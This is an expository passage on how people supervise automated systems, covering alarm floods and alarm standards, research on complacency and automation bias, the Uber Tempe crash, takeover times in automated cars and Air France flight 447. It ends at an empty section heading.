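Operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, had too many alarms. On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the plant, and staff spent several hours trying to keep part of it running. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, investigated. Its report, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists among the failures a control valve that was shut although the control system showed it as open. Liquid built up behind the valve and overflowed into the pipes leading to the flare, where the refinery burned off waste gas. A pipe broke, and the escaping hydrocarbons exploded, injuring 26 people.

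The official investigation found that the two operators received 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.3 seconds. If each alarm had needed half a minute, handling them all would have required about 13 people. HSE concluded that the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also criticised the control screens for lacking an overview of the process, which might have helped the operators see how the problems were connected.

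Unlike the false alarms in the earlier calculation, many of the alarms in an alarm flood may be correct. One fault can disturb dozens of measurements, and each may cross its own threshold, so the demands on staff arrive together, as they did with the stalled taxis in San Francisco. A designer who examines every alarm separately could therefore approve them all and still produce a system that nobody can use in an emergency.

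A plant can have hundreds of alarms and still lack an important one. Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers recommended documenting the operator's response to each alarm and limiting the total to a number one operator can monitor. But it also recommended a critical high-level alarm on the drum that collects liquid before it reaches the flare, linked to prompt removal of the liquid.

### What alarm standards require

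The process industries have since turned such lessons into standards. EEMUA, a British association of industrial equipment users, published a guide to alarm systems in 1999. The American standard ISA-18.2 followed in 2009, and the international standard IEC 62682 in 2014. Both standards define an alarm as a signal of an abnormal condition that requires a timely response from the operator. Information that requires no response belongs in a log or on a display.

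For each proposed alarm, a plant's staff have to establish what the operator should do, how much time the operator has to do it and what will happen if nobody responds. They base its priority on the urgency and the consequences. Guidance suggests making about 80% of alarms low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, because a high priority doesn't help operators pick out the most important alarms if most alarms have it.

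An average of about one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable for one operator, and about two is the most an operator can manage. More than ten in ten minutes is a flood, and floods should take up less than 1% of the time. The rate at Milford Haven was about 26 times the flood threshold. These recommended rates are targets, not strict limits, and a plant can meet the average and still have a dangerous flood once a year.

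The standards also require companies to monitor how their alarms perform, control changes to them and audit the system. Operators may shelve a nuisance alarm, which means silencing it temporarily, but the company has to keep track of shelved alarms. A similar record on the Royal Majesty could have reminded the crew to restore the depth alarm after leaving harbour.

### Evidence from a redesigned hospital ward

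On a cardiology ward at Boston Medical Center, heart monitors gave audible warnings that stopped by themselves when the reading returned to normal, so nurses could wait for the sound to end. The staff tried changing the heart-rate limits and replacing the warnings with alarms that a nurse had to attend to, much like those the NTSB had recommended for ships. Deborah Whalen and colleagues reported in 2014 that audible alarms had fallen by 89%, from nearly 88,000 a week to about 10,000.

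This is good evidence that a redesign can remove most of the noise, although it compares only one ward before and after the change. It is weaker evidence about detection, because nurses who hear fewer alarms do not necessarily catch more emergencies. To measure detection, a hospital would have to compare how often and how quickly nurses responded to real emergencies under the old and new designs. Emergencies are rare on a single ward, so researchers would need many wards, a long trial or staged faults to get a reliable answer.

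## How supervisors lose track of a reliable machine, and what keeps them attentive

Alarms cover only the faults that designers expected, so somebody still has to watch the machine. People do this badly when the machine nearly always works, and psychologists distinguish four reasons. Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare signals, declines over time. Automation complacency leads people to check a machine too little because it has usually worked. Automation bias leads them to follow a machine's advice, or to do nothing when it gives no warning, despite contrary evidence. And people who watch a machine make decisions may understand the situation less well than people who make the decisions themselves. The distinction is useful because a rest break, for example, may restore vigilance without changing how much a person trusts the machine.

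### Falling vigilance

During the Second World War, British radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed more signals as their watches went on. Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory and published the results in 1948. A pointer moved around a blank clock face in small steps, one each second. Twelve times in every half hour, at irregular intervals, it made a double step, and the participant had to press a key. In a two-hour session, participants missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than 25% in each later half hour.

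The experiment involved no automation, so trust in a machine cannot explain the decline. Mental effort may be a better explanation than boredom. Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews concluded from a 2008 review that watching for rare signals is hard and stressful mental work, so a supervisor who appears to be resting may be getting tired.

### Complacency and constant reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave the first experimental evidence that automation can make people complacent. They had 24 people without pilot training do three tasks at once on a simple flight simulator: keep a target centred with a joystick, manage fuel, and watch engine gauges. An automatic routine corrected most of the faults that appeared on the gauges, and participants had to correct the ones it missed.

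Each ten-minute block contained 16 gauge faults. For half of the participants, the routine caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 or nine. For the other half, it switched between 14 and nine from block to block. Participants with the changing routine caught 82% of the faults it missed, while those with a constant routine caught 33%.

In another experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues removed the joystick and fuel tasks. Participants then detected the routine's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. They were evidently able to watch the gauges, but paid them less attention when they had other work to do and the routine's reliability was constant.

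Experienced people are also susceptible. In a 2005 simulation by Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman, air traffic controllers used a device that warned them of conflicts between aircraft. When the device missed a conflict, far fewer controllers noticed it than when they worked without the device.

### Automation bias

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied automation bias in 1999 with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right.

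The aid failed six times to signal an event that the gauges showed. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of these events, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. Failing to act because a machine gave no alert is called an error of omission. The aid also gave six recommendations that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed them 65% of the time. Acting on a machine's wrong advice is called an error of commission.

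Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had found similar behaviour among airline pilots a year earlier. Every pilot who received a false engine-fire message in the simulator shut the engine down, though they said in interviews that they would not do so on such a message alone. About two-thirds of them remembered at least one confirming sign that had not been there. This suggests that they had not deliberately chosen to risk shutting down a healthy engine as a precaution, though that choice may be sensible when the alternative is a fire.

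### An explanation based on attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because attention plays a central part in both. A supervisor with several tasks has to divide attention among them, and it is easy to give less to a machine that rarely fails. If nothing goes wrong, checking seems to have been unnecessary, and the supervisor checks even less. Advice from a machine can also reduce checking, because a person who already has an answer has less reason to examine the original data. Some people look at a reading that contradicts the advice but don't take in what it means.

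Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both novices and experts. Simple practice did not overcome the complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented the bias, which also affected teams. These findings count against the common response of telling supervisors to be more careful.

Training can still help. In one of Skitka and Mosier's experiments, training people to verify the machine's advice reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. A likely reason is that a recommendation prompts people to apply their training, but nothing prompts them to check when the machine gives no recommendation.

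### Watching decisions instead of making them

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the effects of passive control in 1995. Participants made decisions in a car navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists. The five conditions ranged from fully manual work, through recommendations and approvals, to full automation. The expert system then failed, and the participants had to make the decisions by themselves.

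After the automation failed, people who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than people who had worked manually throughout. They also understood the situation less well, although their perception of its basic elements had not declined in the same way. The loss was smaller when participants had done more of the decision-making themselves.

Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause. Their participants had taken in the facts but had not needed to combine them, much as some of the 747 pilots looked at the mode label without realising their aircraft would not descend. Making people look more often would not be enough to prevent this. However, the experiment used a simple task and a complete breakdown, so it has the limits already described for studies of levels of automation.

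### When checking less often is sensible

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers were too quick to blame missed faults on complacency. A supervisor cannot look at everything at once and should look less often at things that seldom go wrong. Even a supervisor who divides their attention perfectly will therefore sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears. Moray and Inagaki proposed calling people complacent only if they check less often than the best possible strategy requires, and sceptical if they check more often.

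A simple calculation shows how reliability affects that strategy. Suppose that faults occur λ times an hour, each check costs c, and each fault costs D for every hour that it goes unnoticed. A supervisor who checks every T hours spends c/T an hour on checking. A fault waits T/2 hours on average before the next check, so unnoticed faults cost about λDT/2 an hour. The total is lowest when

T = √(2c / λD).

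In a hypothetical plant, a check costs £1 in staff time, an unnoticed fault costs £500 an hour, and a fault occurs once in 1,000 hours. Checking every two hours keeps the total cost lowest. If engineers make the machine a hundred times more reliable, the best interval between checks becomes 20 hours. An operator who follows this schedule may then discover a fault nearly 20 hours late without having neglected anything.

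The formula assumes that damage builds up steadily and that the supervisor can still limit it at the next check. But in driving, a hazard can become a collision within seconds. A driver who needs three seconds to respond cannot safely look away for ten, however rare hazards are. Reliability can justify less checking here only if the machine can also handle the hazard or warn the driver in time.

Researchers can distinguish sensible sampling from neglect only if they record what people checked as well as what they missed. They also need a standard for how much checking the task required, based on the failure rate, the harm a missed fault would cause and the other work waiting. They can test further by changing these conditions, since sensible supervisors should check more when failures become more likely or more harmful.

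The 1993 experiment falls short of this standard because it inferred complacency from detection rates. People with the changing routine caught far more faults while doing the same three tasks, which shows that better monitoring was possible, but not how much monitoring would have been best.

Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey came closer in 2008. Their 24 participants managed a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers compared the readings each person examined before accepting a diagnosis with the readings needed to verify it. Participants checked too little by this standard, and those who later followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least. A participant might still reply that complete verification was not worth the time, so the standard depends partly on the stakes.

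### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. Its operator was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes, second by second, what the car and the operator were doing.

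The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. The software classified her at various times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, a rule discarded her earlier positions. Without them, the software could not calculate her movement across the road, and it predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. Its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

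With 1.2 seconds left, the system predicted a collision that it could not avoid within its braking limits. Another rule, called action suppression, then held back braking for one second. Uber had introduced this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay was meant to give the system time to verify the hazard, or the operator time to take control, but the system did not alert her when it began.

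When the one second ended, the system still could not avoid a collision within its limits. Its rules did not permit hard braking merely to make an impact less severe. At 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually.

Volvo's emergency braking system was off. The two companies considered it incompatible with Uber's system because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. In Volvo's later simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

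The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent almost 11 minutes, or 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. One look lasted 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before impact, looked up with one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the tablet's records showed no interaction at the time.

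The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. A rough calculation supports this. At 44 mph, with the braking that police judged possible on that road, the car needed about 70 feet to stop. A reaction time of 1.5 seconds would add about 100 feet, for a total of about 170 feet, and the operator had a clear line of sight for 350 feet.

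She had driven this route in autonomous mode 73 times, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. Such experience could easily make a serious failure seem unlikely. But operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, so the hazard was familiar. She was not sampling the road sensibly when she looked away for many seconds in a moving car.

Uber had also removed a safeguard, the second person in each car. Until the autumn of 2017, one person watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber gave both jobs to one person after installing a simpler tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. GM's Cruise, which was also testing driverless cars, used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019).

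A camera in each Uber car recorded the operator, but managers seldom watched the video unless somebody had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy, and the company retrained nine and dismissed nine. The investigators found no evidence that anybody had reviewed video of the Tempe operator before the crash. Because most checks followed a report, the 18 cases give little idea of how common phone use was among Uber's 254 operators in Tempe and their colleagues elsewhere. Random checks would have let managers estimate this.

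The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and inadequate measures against complacency. Other contributing factors it cited were Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

The report calls the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That is plausible, though one case cannot show whether trust in the car, boredom or the show mattered most. Whatever the cause, the design was weak because Uber's rules held back the brakes on the assumption that a person was watching, and the company had little information about whether anyone was.

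### Comparing the remedies

Periodic manual control has some of the most direct experimental support. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy used the engine-gauge task again. Participants monitored the automation for 40 minutes and detected few of its failures. Some then did the gauge task by hand for ten minutes before the automation resumed. Afterwards, they caught significantly more failures than those who had used the automation throughout. The improvement also appeared when the researchers returned the task only to people who had been monitoring poorly.

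The experiment was done in a laboratory, so it does not show how long the benefit would last over months of work. Handing over a real plant or vehicle also carries risks, so an employer would have to choose quiet periods or use a simulator.

Rotation works well against falling vigilance. When Mackworth had participants alternate half an hour on the clock with half an hour of rest, their performance stayed close to its initial level. But rotation does not remove the causes of complacency or automation bias, and a person coming on duty needs time to understand what the process is doing. Supervisors of a complex plant who changed over every half hour could be rested but poorly informed, so rotation is better suited to simple watching tasks.

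A second supervisor, like a second alarm sensor, loses much of its benefit if it tends to miss the same faults as the first. This can happen when both people trust the same machine or rely on each other. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews made about as many automation-bias errors as individuals. Giving each person separate duties may help. After the Tempe crash, Uber made the operator in the driving seat mainly responsible for watching the road, while a colleague recorded events and served as a second monitor.

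Employers can also add artificial faults to a task so that supervisors see faults more often. Some of the evidence comes from a 2005 study of visual search, in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. Airports similarly project false images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

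Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's study is closer to machine supervision. Participants who experienced rare failures of the diagnostic aid during training checked its later advice more thoroughly than those who were only told that it could fail, though the training did not eliminate complacency. Seeding faults during live operation is harder to justify, because nobody can put a real obstacle in front of a test car, and supervisors who often see artificial faults may assume that a real one is another test.

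The evidence for extra activity is weakest when the activity is barely related to the machine's behaviour. In the 1993 experiment, other tasks drew attention away from the gauges. The airline crews who called out mode changes before looking at them had turned a check into a routine. Uber's operators had to tag unusual events, but the tablet showed no requests for input in the last 19 minutes before the crash, so the task could not reveal that the operator had stopped watching. Endsley and Kiris's results suggest giving the supervisor decisions that require understanding the process.

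### Monitoring drivers' hands and eyes

Partial driving automation steers the car and controls its speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. Some systems measure force on the steering wheel to check that the driver is holding it, while others use a camera to track where the driver is looking. A wheel sensor can detect that a driver has let go, but not that a driver holding the wheel is daydreaming or reading a message.

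NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, found evidence that drivers using Tesla's Autopilot monitored it poorly. In findings published in April 2024, it identified 59 crashes in which the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before the crash, including 19 in which it had been visible for ten or more. It concluded that the system's checks on driver engagement were too weak for what the system allowed drivers to do. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings through a software update, but further crashes led NHTSA to review whether the update was adequate.

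In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems and found one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. IIHS tested, among other things, whether a system monitored both the driver's hands and eyes, how quickly it warned an inattentive driver, and whether it slowed the car if the driver did not respond. The ratings did not measure crashes. In a separate analysis that year, IIHS and its sister organisation found little evidence that partial automation itself prevented crashes.

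Warnings change behaviour, though not always as intended. In another IIHS study published in 2024, 14 people drove a Tesla for a month, covering more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. The number of warnings that escalated because the driver had not responded fell by 64% after the first week. But drivers also did more unrelated activities and took both hands off the wheel more often around the time of the warnings. They seem to have learned how to keep the warnings from escalating, which is easier than staying attentive.

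Cameras provide better evidence about attention, but they do not guarantee that the driver will respond. BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, uses a camera to monitor the driver's gaze. In 2024 the NTSB opened investigations into two fatal crashes in which Ford cars using the system hit stationary vehicles at night. Two crashes cannot show whether camera monitoring lowers overall risk. Researchers would need to compare crash rates for similar drivers and roads with different kinds of monitoring.

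More elaborate sensors still give limited information about what a person understands. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) recorded eye movements, brain activity, heartbeat, breathing and skin responses while 31 people worked on a flight simulator. They paused the task twelve times to ask questions about the situation, then tested how well the signals predicted the answers. They measured the share of variation in scores that a model could predict in data not used to train it, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

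The models reached 0.36 for overall awareness, 0.14 for perceiving the situation, 0.00 for understanding what it meant and 0.26 for anticipating what would happen next. Smith and colleagues used research equipment in a single 24-minute session, so better models may be possible. For now, a camera can detect whether a driver is looking at the road much more reliably than sensors can detect whether the driver understands what the car is about to do.

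## Preparing a person to take over

Even a supervisor who is watching closely needs time to take over from a machine. They have to notice the problem, understand it and act, and the action has to take effect before harm occurs. The time available for all this is the time budget, and a handover can succeed only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act + time for the action to work ≤ time until harm.

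The right-hand side depends mostly on the machine, including how far ahead its sensors reach and how early it alerts the person to take over. The left-hand side depends on the person, including what else they are doing and how recently they have practised.

### A time budget for a motorway hazard

Suppose a car is driving itself at 30 metres per second, about 67 mph, while the driver watches a film. The car detects a stationary lorry 210 metres ahead and sounds a request to take over. At that speed, it would reach the lorry in seven seconds. Hard braking, at 7.5 metres per second squared, would stop it in 60 metres, so the driver must start braking within the first 150 metres. That leaves five seconds to notice the request, understand it and press the pedal.

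Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies that had 4,556 participants in total. They measured takeover time from the request, or from the appearance of the hazard, until the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages in individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

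Their statistical model gives estimates for particular conditions, which we can use to fill in the budget. The first two averages below come directly from the model, and the third combines two of its effects. The fourth adds one second, because drivers in these experiments were about a second slower on their first takeover than on their next. The last column is an illustration that assumes individual times have a long tail of slow responses (a lognormal distribution) and a standard deviation equal to 40% of the average.

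| Driver's situation | Average time to act | Drivers who brake too late |
|---|---|---|
| Film on a mounted screen, no other traffic | 2.15 s | 1% |
| Phone in hand, no other traffic | 2.71 s | 4% |
| Phone in hand, other traffic nearby | 3.25 s | 9% |
| The same, on the driver's first takeover | about 4.25 s | 27% |

The average driver brakes in time in every row, but in the last row more than a quarter of drivers do not. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because the model's averages already include some first attempts. Whatever the exact figure, an average can look safe even when many drivers brake too late to avoid a collision.

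Zhang and colleagues give the same warning about their own results. Conditions with longer average takeover times also had a wider spread, so the average gives some information about slow drivers, but not about extreme cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep. Experimenters also left out participants who never responded, which makes the published averages too low. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took over when there was no emergency, and their times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds.

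A designer has to decide what the car will do if the driver doesn't take over in time. Under UN rules for automated lane keeping, a car normally has to wait at least ten seconds after requesting a takeover before it begins an emergency stop.

A slow takeover is not always bad, since drivers with time to spare may check their mirrors or adjust their seat first. In the meta-analysis, drivers took 3.95 seconds on average when urgency was low and 2.25 seconds when it was high. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise against designing for the shortest possible average takeover time. They suggest giving drivers more time, using sensors that reach further ahead or warnings from other vehicles.

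They also advise against allowing handheld devices where an urgent takeover is possible. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to requests they could hear or feel than to purely visual ones, though only a handful of studies made that comparison. Age had no consistent effect, even in experiments that compared people in their early twenties with people of about 70. Nearly all the experiments took place in simulators, where drivers are in no danger and may see less reason to hurry.

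### Why good control comes later

Takeover time is measured only up to the driver's first input, which may come long before they are driving well. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in a 2014 simulator study that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation handed back control. In a 2013 experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues, drivers given five seconds' warning of an obstacle reacted sooner than those given seven, but generally handled the car less well. Drivers may respond quickly only because they have no time to look around first.

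Drivers can also look at a hazard and still fail to act. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues published experiments in which people supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track. At the end of the drive, the car approached an obstacle that it would not avoid. In one experiment, 21 of the 76 drivers hit it, although all of them had looked at it beforehand. Many had expected the car to deal with it. These drivers noticed the obstacle in time but did not understand that they had to act.

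The evidence on how well drivers take over is less clear than the evidence on how quickly they do it. Bradley Weaver and Patricia DeLucia combined 51 experiments in a 2022 meta-analysis. Drivers took over less well when they were engaged in other activities, especially activities that made the same demands on them as driving does. The evidence that shorter time budgets made takeovers worse was only weak. Giving drivers additional information during the takeover made no difference, at least in the forms that researchers had tried.

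### When a machine hands over at its limit

In the motorway example, the car was driving normally when it prompted the driver to take over. A handover is harder if the machine was already having trouble. The standard example is Norman's silent autopilot, which keeps correcting a growing pull to one side. Woods and Sarter call the result a "bumpy" transfer of control, in which the crew take over late or unprepared and the aircraft departs sharply from its path.

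Switching off the autopilot nearly destroyed a China Airlines Boeing 747 over the Pacific in February 1985. At 41,000 feet, the outermost engine on the right lost power. The autopilot kept the wings level by turning the control wheel further and further to the left, but it could not use the rudder, which would have corrected the imbalance more directly. The aircraft slowed while the crew tried to restart the engine. When the captain switched off the autopilot, its correction disappeared, and the aircraft rolled to the right and fell more than 30,000 feet before he recovered control. Everyone on board survived.

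When the captain took over, the aircraft needed a large correction at once, and he had little margin left. He had not made the series of small corrections from which he could have judged how large it should be. An earlier handover would have been easier in each of these respects, but he would have needed a reason to take over while the aircraft still seemed to be flying normally.

Woods and Sarter propose a series of signals that become stronger as the machine's difficulties grow. They want displays and warnings to show when the automation is having trouble, taking extreme action, or approaching the end of its range, and when different systems are competing for control of the same part of the aircraft.

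Suppose an autopilot is using 30% of its available roll control to hold the wings level and needs another five percentage points every minute. A single alarm at 95% would give the crew one minute before the autopilot ran out of control. A marker on the main flight display at 50% would give them ten minutes. A written message could follow at 70%, and a sound at 85%, with three minutes left.

Such signals can easily give the crew too much information. Woods and Sarter describe a sound that plays whenever the automation adjusts the aircraft's trim, which it does routinely. Crews would hear it constantly without learning whether the automation was in difficulty. A signal can also interrupt more serious work, or come too late to warn the crew before the handover. Woods and Sarter warn against adding an alarm for each new problem, because crews then have to sort through all the alarms in an emergency.

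The hardest part is deciding what counts as extreme. Using half the available control may be normal in turbulence but a sign of trouble in smooth air, so a fixed threshold would be too low for turbulence or too high for smooth air. Woods and Sarter left this question to prototypes and tests with crews, so their proposal is a well-reasoned design target with no experimental results of its own.

### Choosing a response by the speed of failure

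Staged signals help only with failures that develop gradually. For faster failures, the designer has to decide in advance how much a person can do. Bainbridge based this choice on how quickly the process becomes dangerous and whether it can be shut down.

If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. An aircraft in flight cannot be shut down, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilise it. Failures that develop within seconds need an automatic response. If the process can safely wait for several minutes, a person can work out what has gone wrong and choose a remedy.

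Between these extremes, operators can "buy time" with a response they have practised so often that it needs almost no thought. The response only has to keep the process safe until the operator can diagnose the problem. For this to work, Bainbridge wrote, operators need frequent practice on a realistic simulator, and the people who design the training need to understand the possible failures well enough to cover every type. If the response involves more actions than a person can make in the time available, the machine should do some of them.

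The driver approaching the lorry has five seconds, which is enough time to make a practised response such as braking, but not to work out what is wrong. Automatic emergency braking would still be a sensible backup. Pilots who lose their airspeed readings at high altitude have somewhat longer. Airlines teach them a response meant to give them more time, but the crew of Air France flight 447 did not use it.

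### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's air accident investigation authority, the BEA, reconstructed the last minutes from the flight recorders. Its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) traces the start of the emergency to ice crystals in the Pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that measure air pressure so that computers can calculate airspeed.

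The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet near a band of tropical storms. The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat, who had 807 hours on the type, was flying the aircraft. The co-pilot on the left had 4,479 hours and was monitoring.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The pilot flying takes the controls |
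| 5 seconds | A stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 seconds | The monitoring pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The speed on the left-hand display becomes correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds |
| About 1 minute | All three displayed speeds agree |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

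When the measured speeds suddenly dropped, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, as designed. The flight control computers also changed from "normal law" to "alternate law". A control law is the set of rules that turns a pilot's stick movements into movements of the aircraft's control surfaces. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. In normal law, the computers limit that angle, so an A330 cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. Alternate law removed this protection and left only a warning.

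The aircraft was still level and controllable. Within two seconds it had rolled about eight degrees to the right, and the pilot flying responded with large sideways movements of the stick. He also pulled back, and the nose rose to 11 degrees in ten seconds. According to the BEA, he needed only moderate corrections to keep the wings level, because alternate law would practically have held the aircraft in level flight without him pulling or pushing the stick. Instead it climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed rapidly.

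The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend. He lowered the nose, but not enough. When the continuous stall warning began, he applied full thrust and kept pulling back. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, then began to fall. By the time the captain returned, it was dropping at about 10,000 feet per minute. The two co-pilots told him they had lost control and tried everything. None of the three ever mentioned a stall.

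#### What the cockpit told the crew

The computers had detected that the measured speeds were inconsistent, but no message on the crew's screens identified this as the cause. The messages listed only its consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust and the change of control law, and quickly replaced one another. One gave a maximum speed but none gave a minimum, which may have encouraged the pilot flying to fear that he was going too fast. He later said he had the impression that they were going fast, and tried to extend the airbrakes.

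Another rule made the stall warning misleading. The sensors that measure the angle of the airflow are unreliable when the air is moving too slowly, so to prevent false warnings, the computers rejected their readings when all the measured speeds were below 60 knots. But the aircraft was now falling so steeply that the measured speeds dropped below 60 knots, and the warning stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he responded by pulling back, and the warning stopped.

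The flight director also gave poor guidance. Its bars vanished when the speed readings became inconsistent and later came back in a different mode, which directed a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. The BEA thought the pilot flying had probably tried to follow them. The procedure for unreliable airspeed included switching the flight director off, but this crew never started it. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds and may have made the stall warning harder to recognise.

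These weaknesses do not fully explain the accident. The BEA could easily explain the first sharp pull on the stick as a startled reaction, but it could only suggest why the pilot flying kept pulling. He may have been concentrating on the roll or acting on an earlier wish to climb above the cloud. He did not tell the monitoring pilot what he was trying to do, and his stick movements were hard for the monitoring pilot to see.

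#### How much time the crew had

The pilot flying took the stick almost at once, but the crew had to identify the problem in well under a minute. The continuous stall warning came after 46 seconds, and the aircraft left its safe range of flight within the first minute. Lowering the nose would still have recovered it then. The BEA doubted that even a very determined crew who understood the situation could have regained control once the aircraft had settled into a steep stall.

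Unlike the autopilot on the China Airlines 747, the Air France autopilot was not close to its limit when it disconnected. The first disturbance in the measured speeds came only about a second earlier, so staged signals could not have given the crew much notice. A message that the airspeed was unreliable would have been more useful, because it would have linked the alarms to the right procedure.

All three pilots had practised the unreliable airspeed procedure in a simulator during the previous year's training, and the pilot flying had done so only four months before the accident. But the exercise took place at low altitude and produced none of the messages that filled the screens on the night of the accident. Their stall training had also been at lower altitudes, in exercises where they expected the warning and had prepared their response.

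The BEA examined earlier losses of airspeed in cruising flight and found that other crews had not carried out the emergency manoeuvre. Almost all of those who heard a stall warning considered it surprising and irrelevant. Those flights ended safely because the aircraft did not stray far from their paths. The airline, manufacturer and authorities took the safe outcomes as a sign that the procedure was controlling the risk, even though crews were not using it.

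### Which skills fade

Flight 447 raises the question of whether pilots who rarely fly by hand forget how to do it. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested this in 2014 with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varying how much automation the pilots could use. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of position without a map display, deciding the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

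In 2016, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann found clearer losses in manual control. They had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand without a flight director. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, followed the approach path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did.

The two results are compatible. A pilot can keep the basic ability to control an aircraft and still lose some precision, and Haslbeck and Hoermann's test was well suited to detecting small differences in accuracy. But pilots were not randomly assigned to long-haul or short-haul work, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Casner's results are more relevant to flight 447, where the crew's failure to understand the situation was at least as important as the rough handling. More practice with the stick alone would not train the skills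 Casner's pilots had most trouble with.

A more recent example comes from medicine, although the system involved had learned from data. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the system in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

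A fall of six percentage points would matter to patients, but this study cannot establish that the AI system caused it. The study compared two periods, and something else may have changed between them. The patients may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments missed. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, also rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the system.

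Even if the system did cause the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but become used to waiting for a highlighted area, and so searched less actively when there was none. A reminder or a change of routine might restore their attention, while a lost skill would need practice. A stronger study would introduce the system at randomly chosen centres, then test doctors from all the centres without it, both immediately and after a period of unaided work.

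### Practising for surprises

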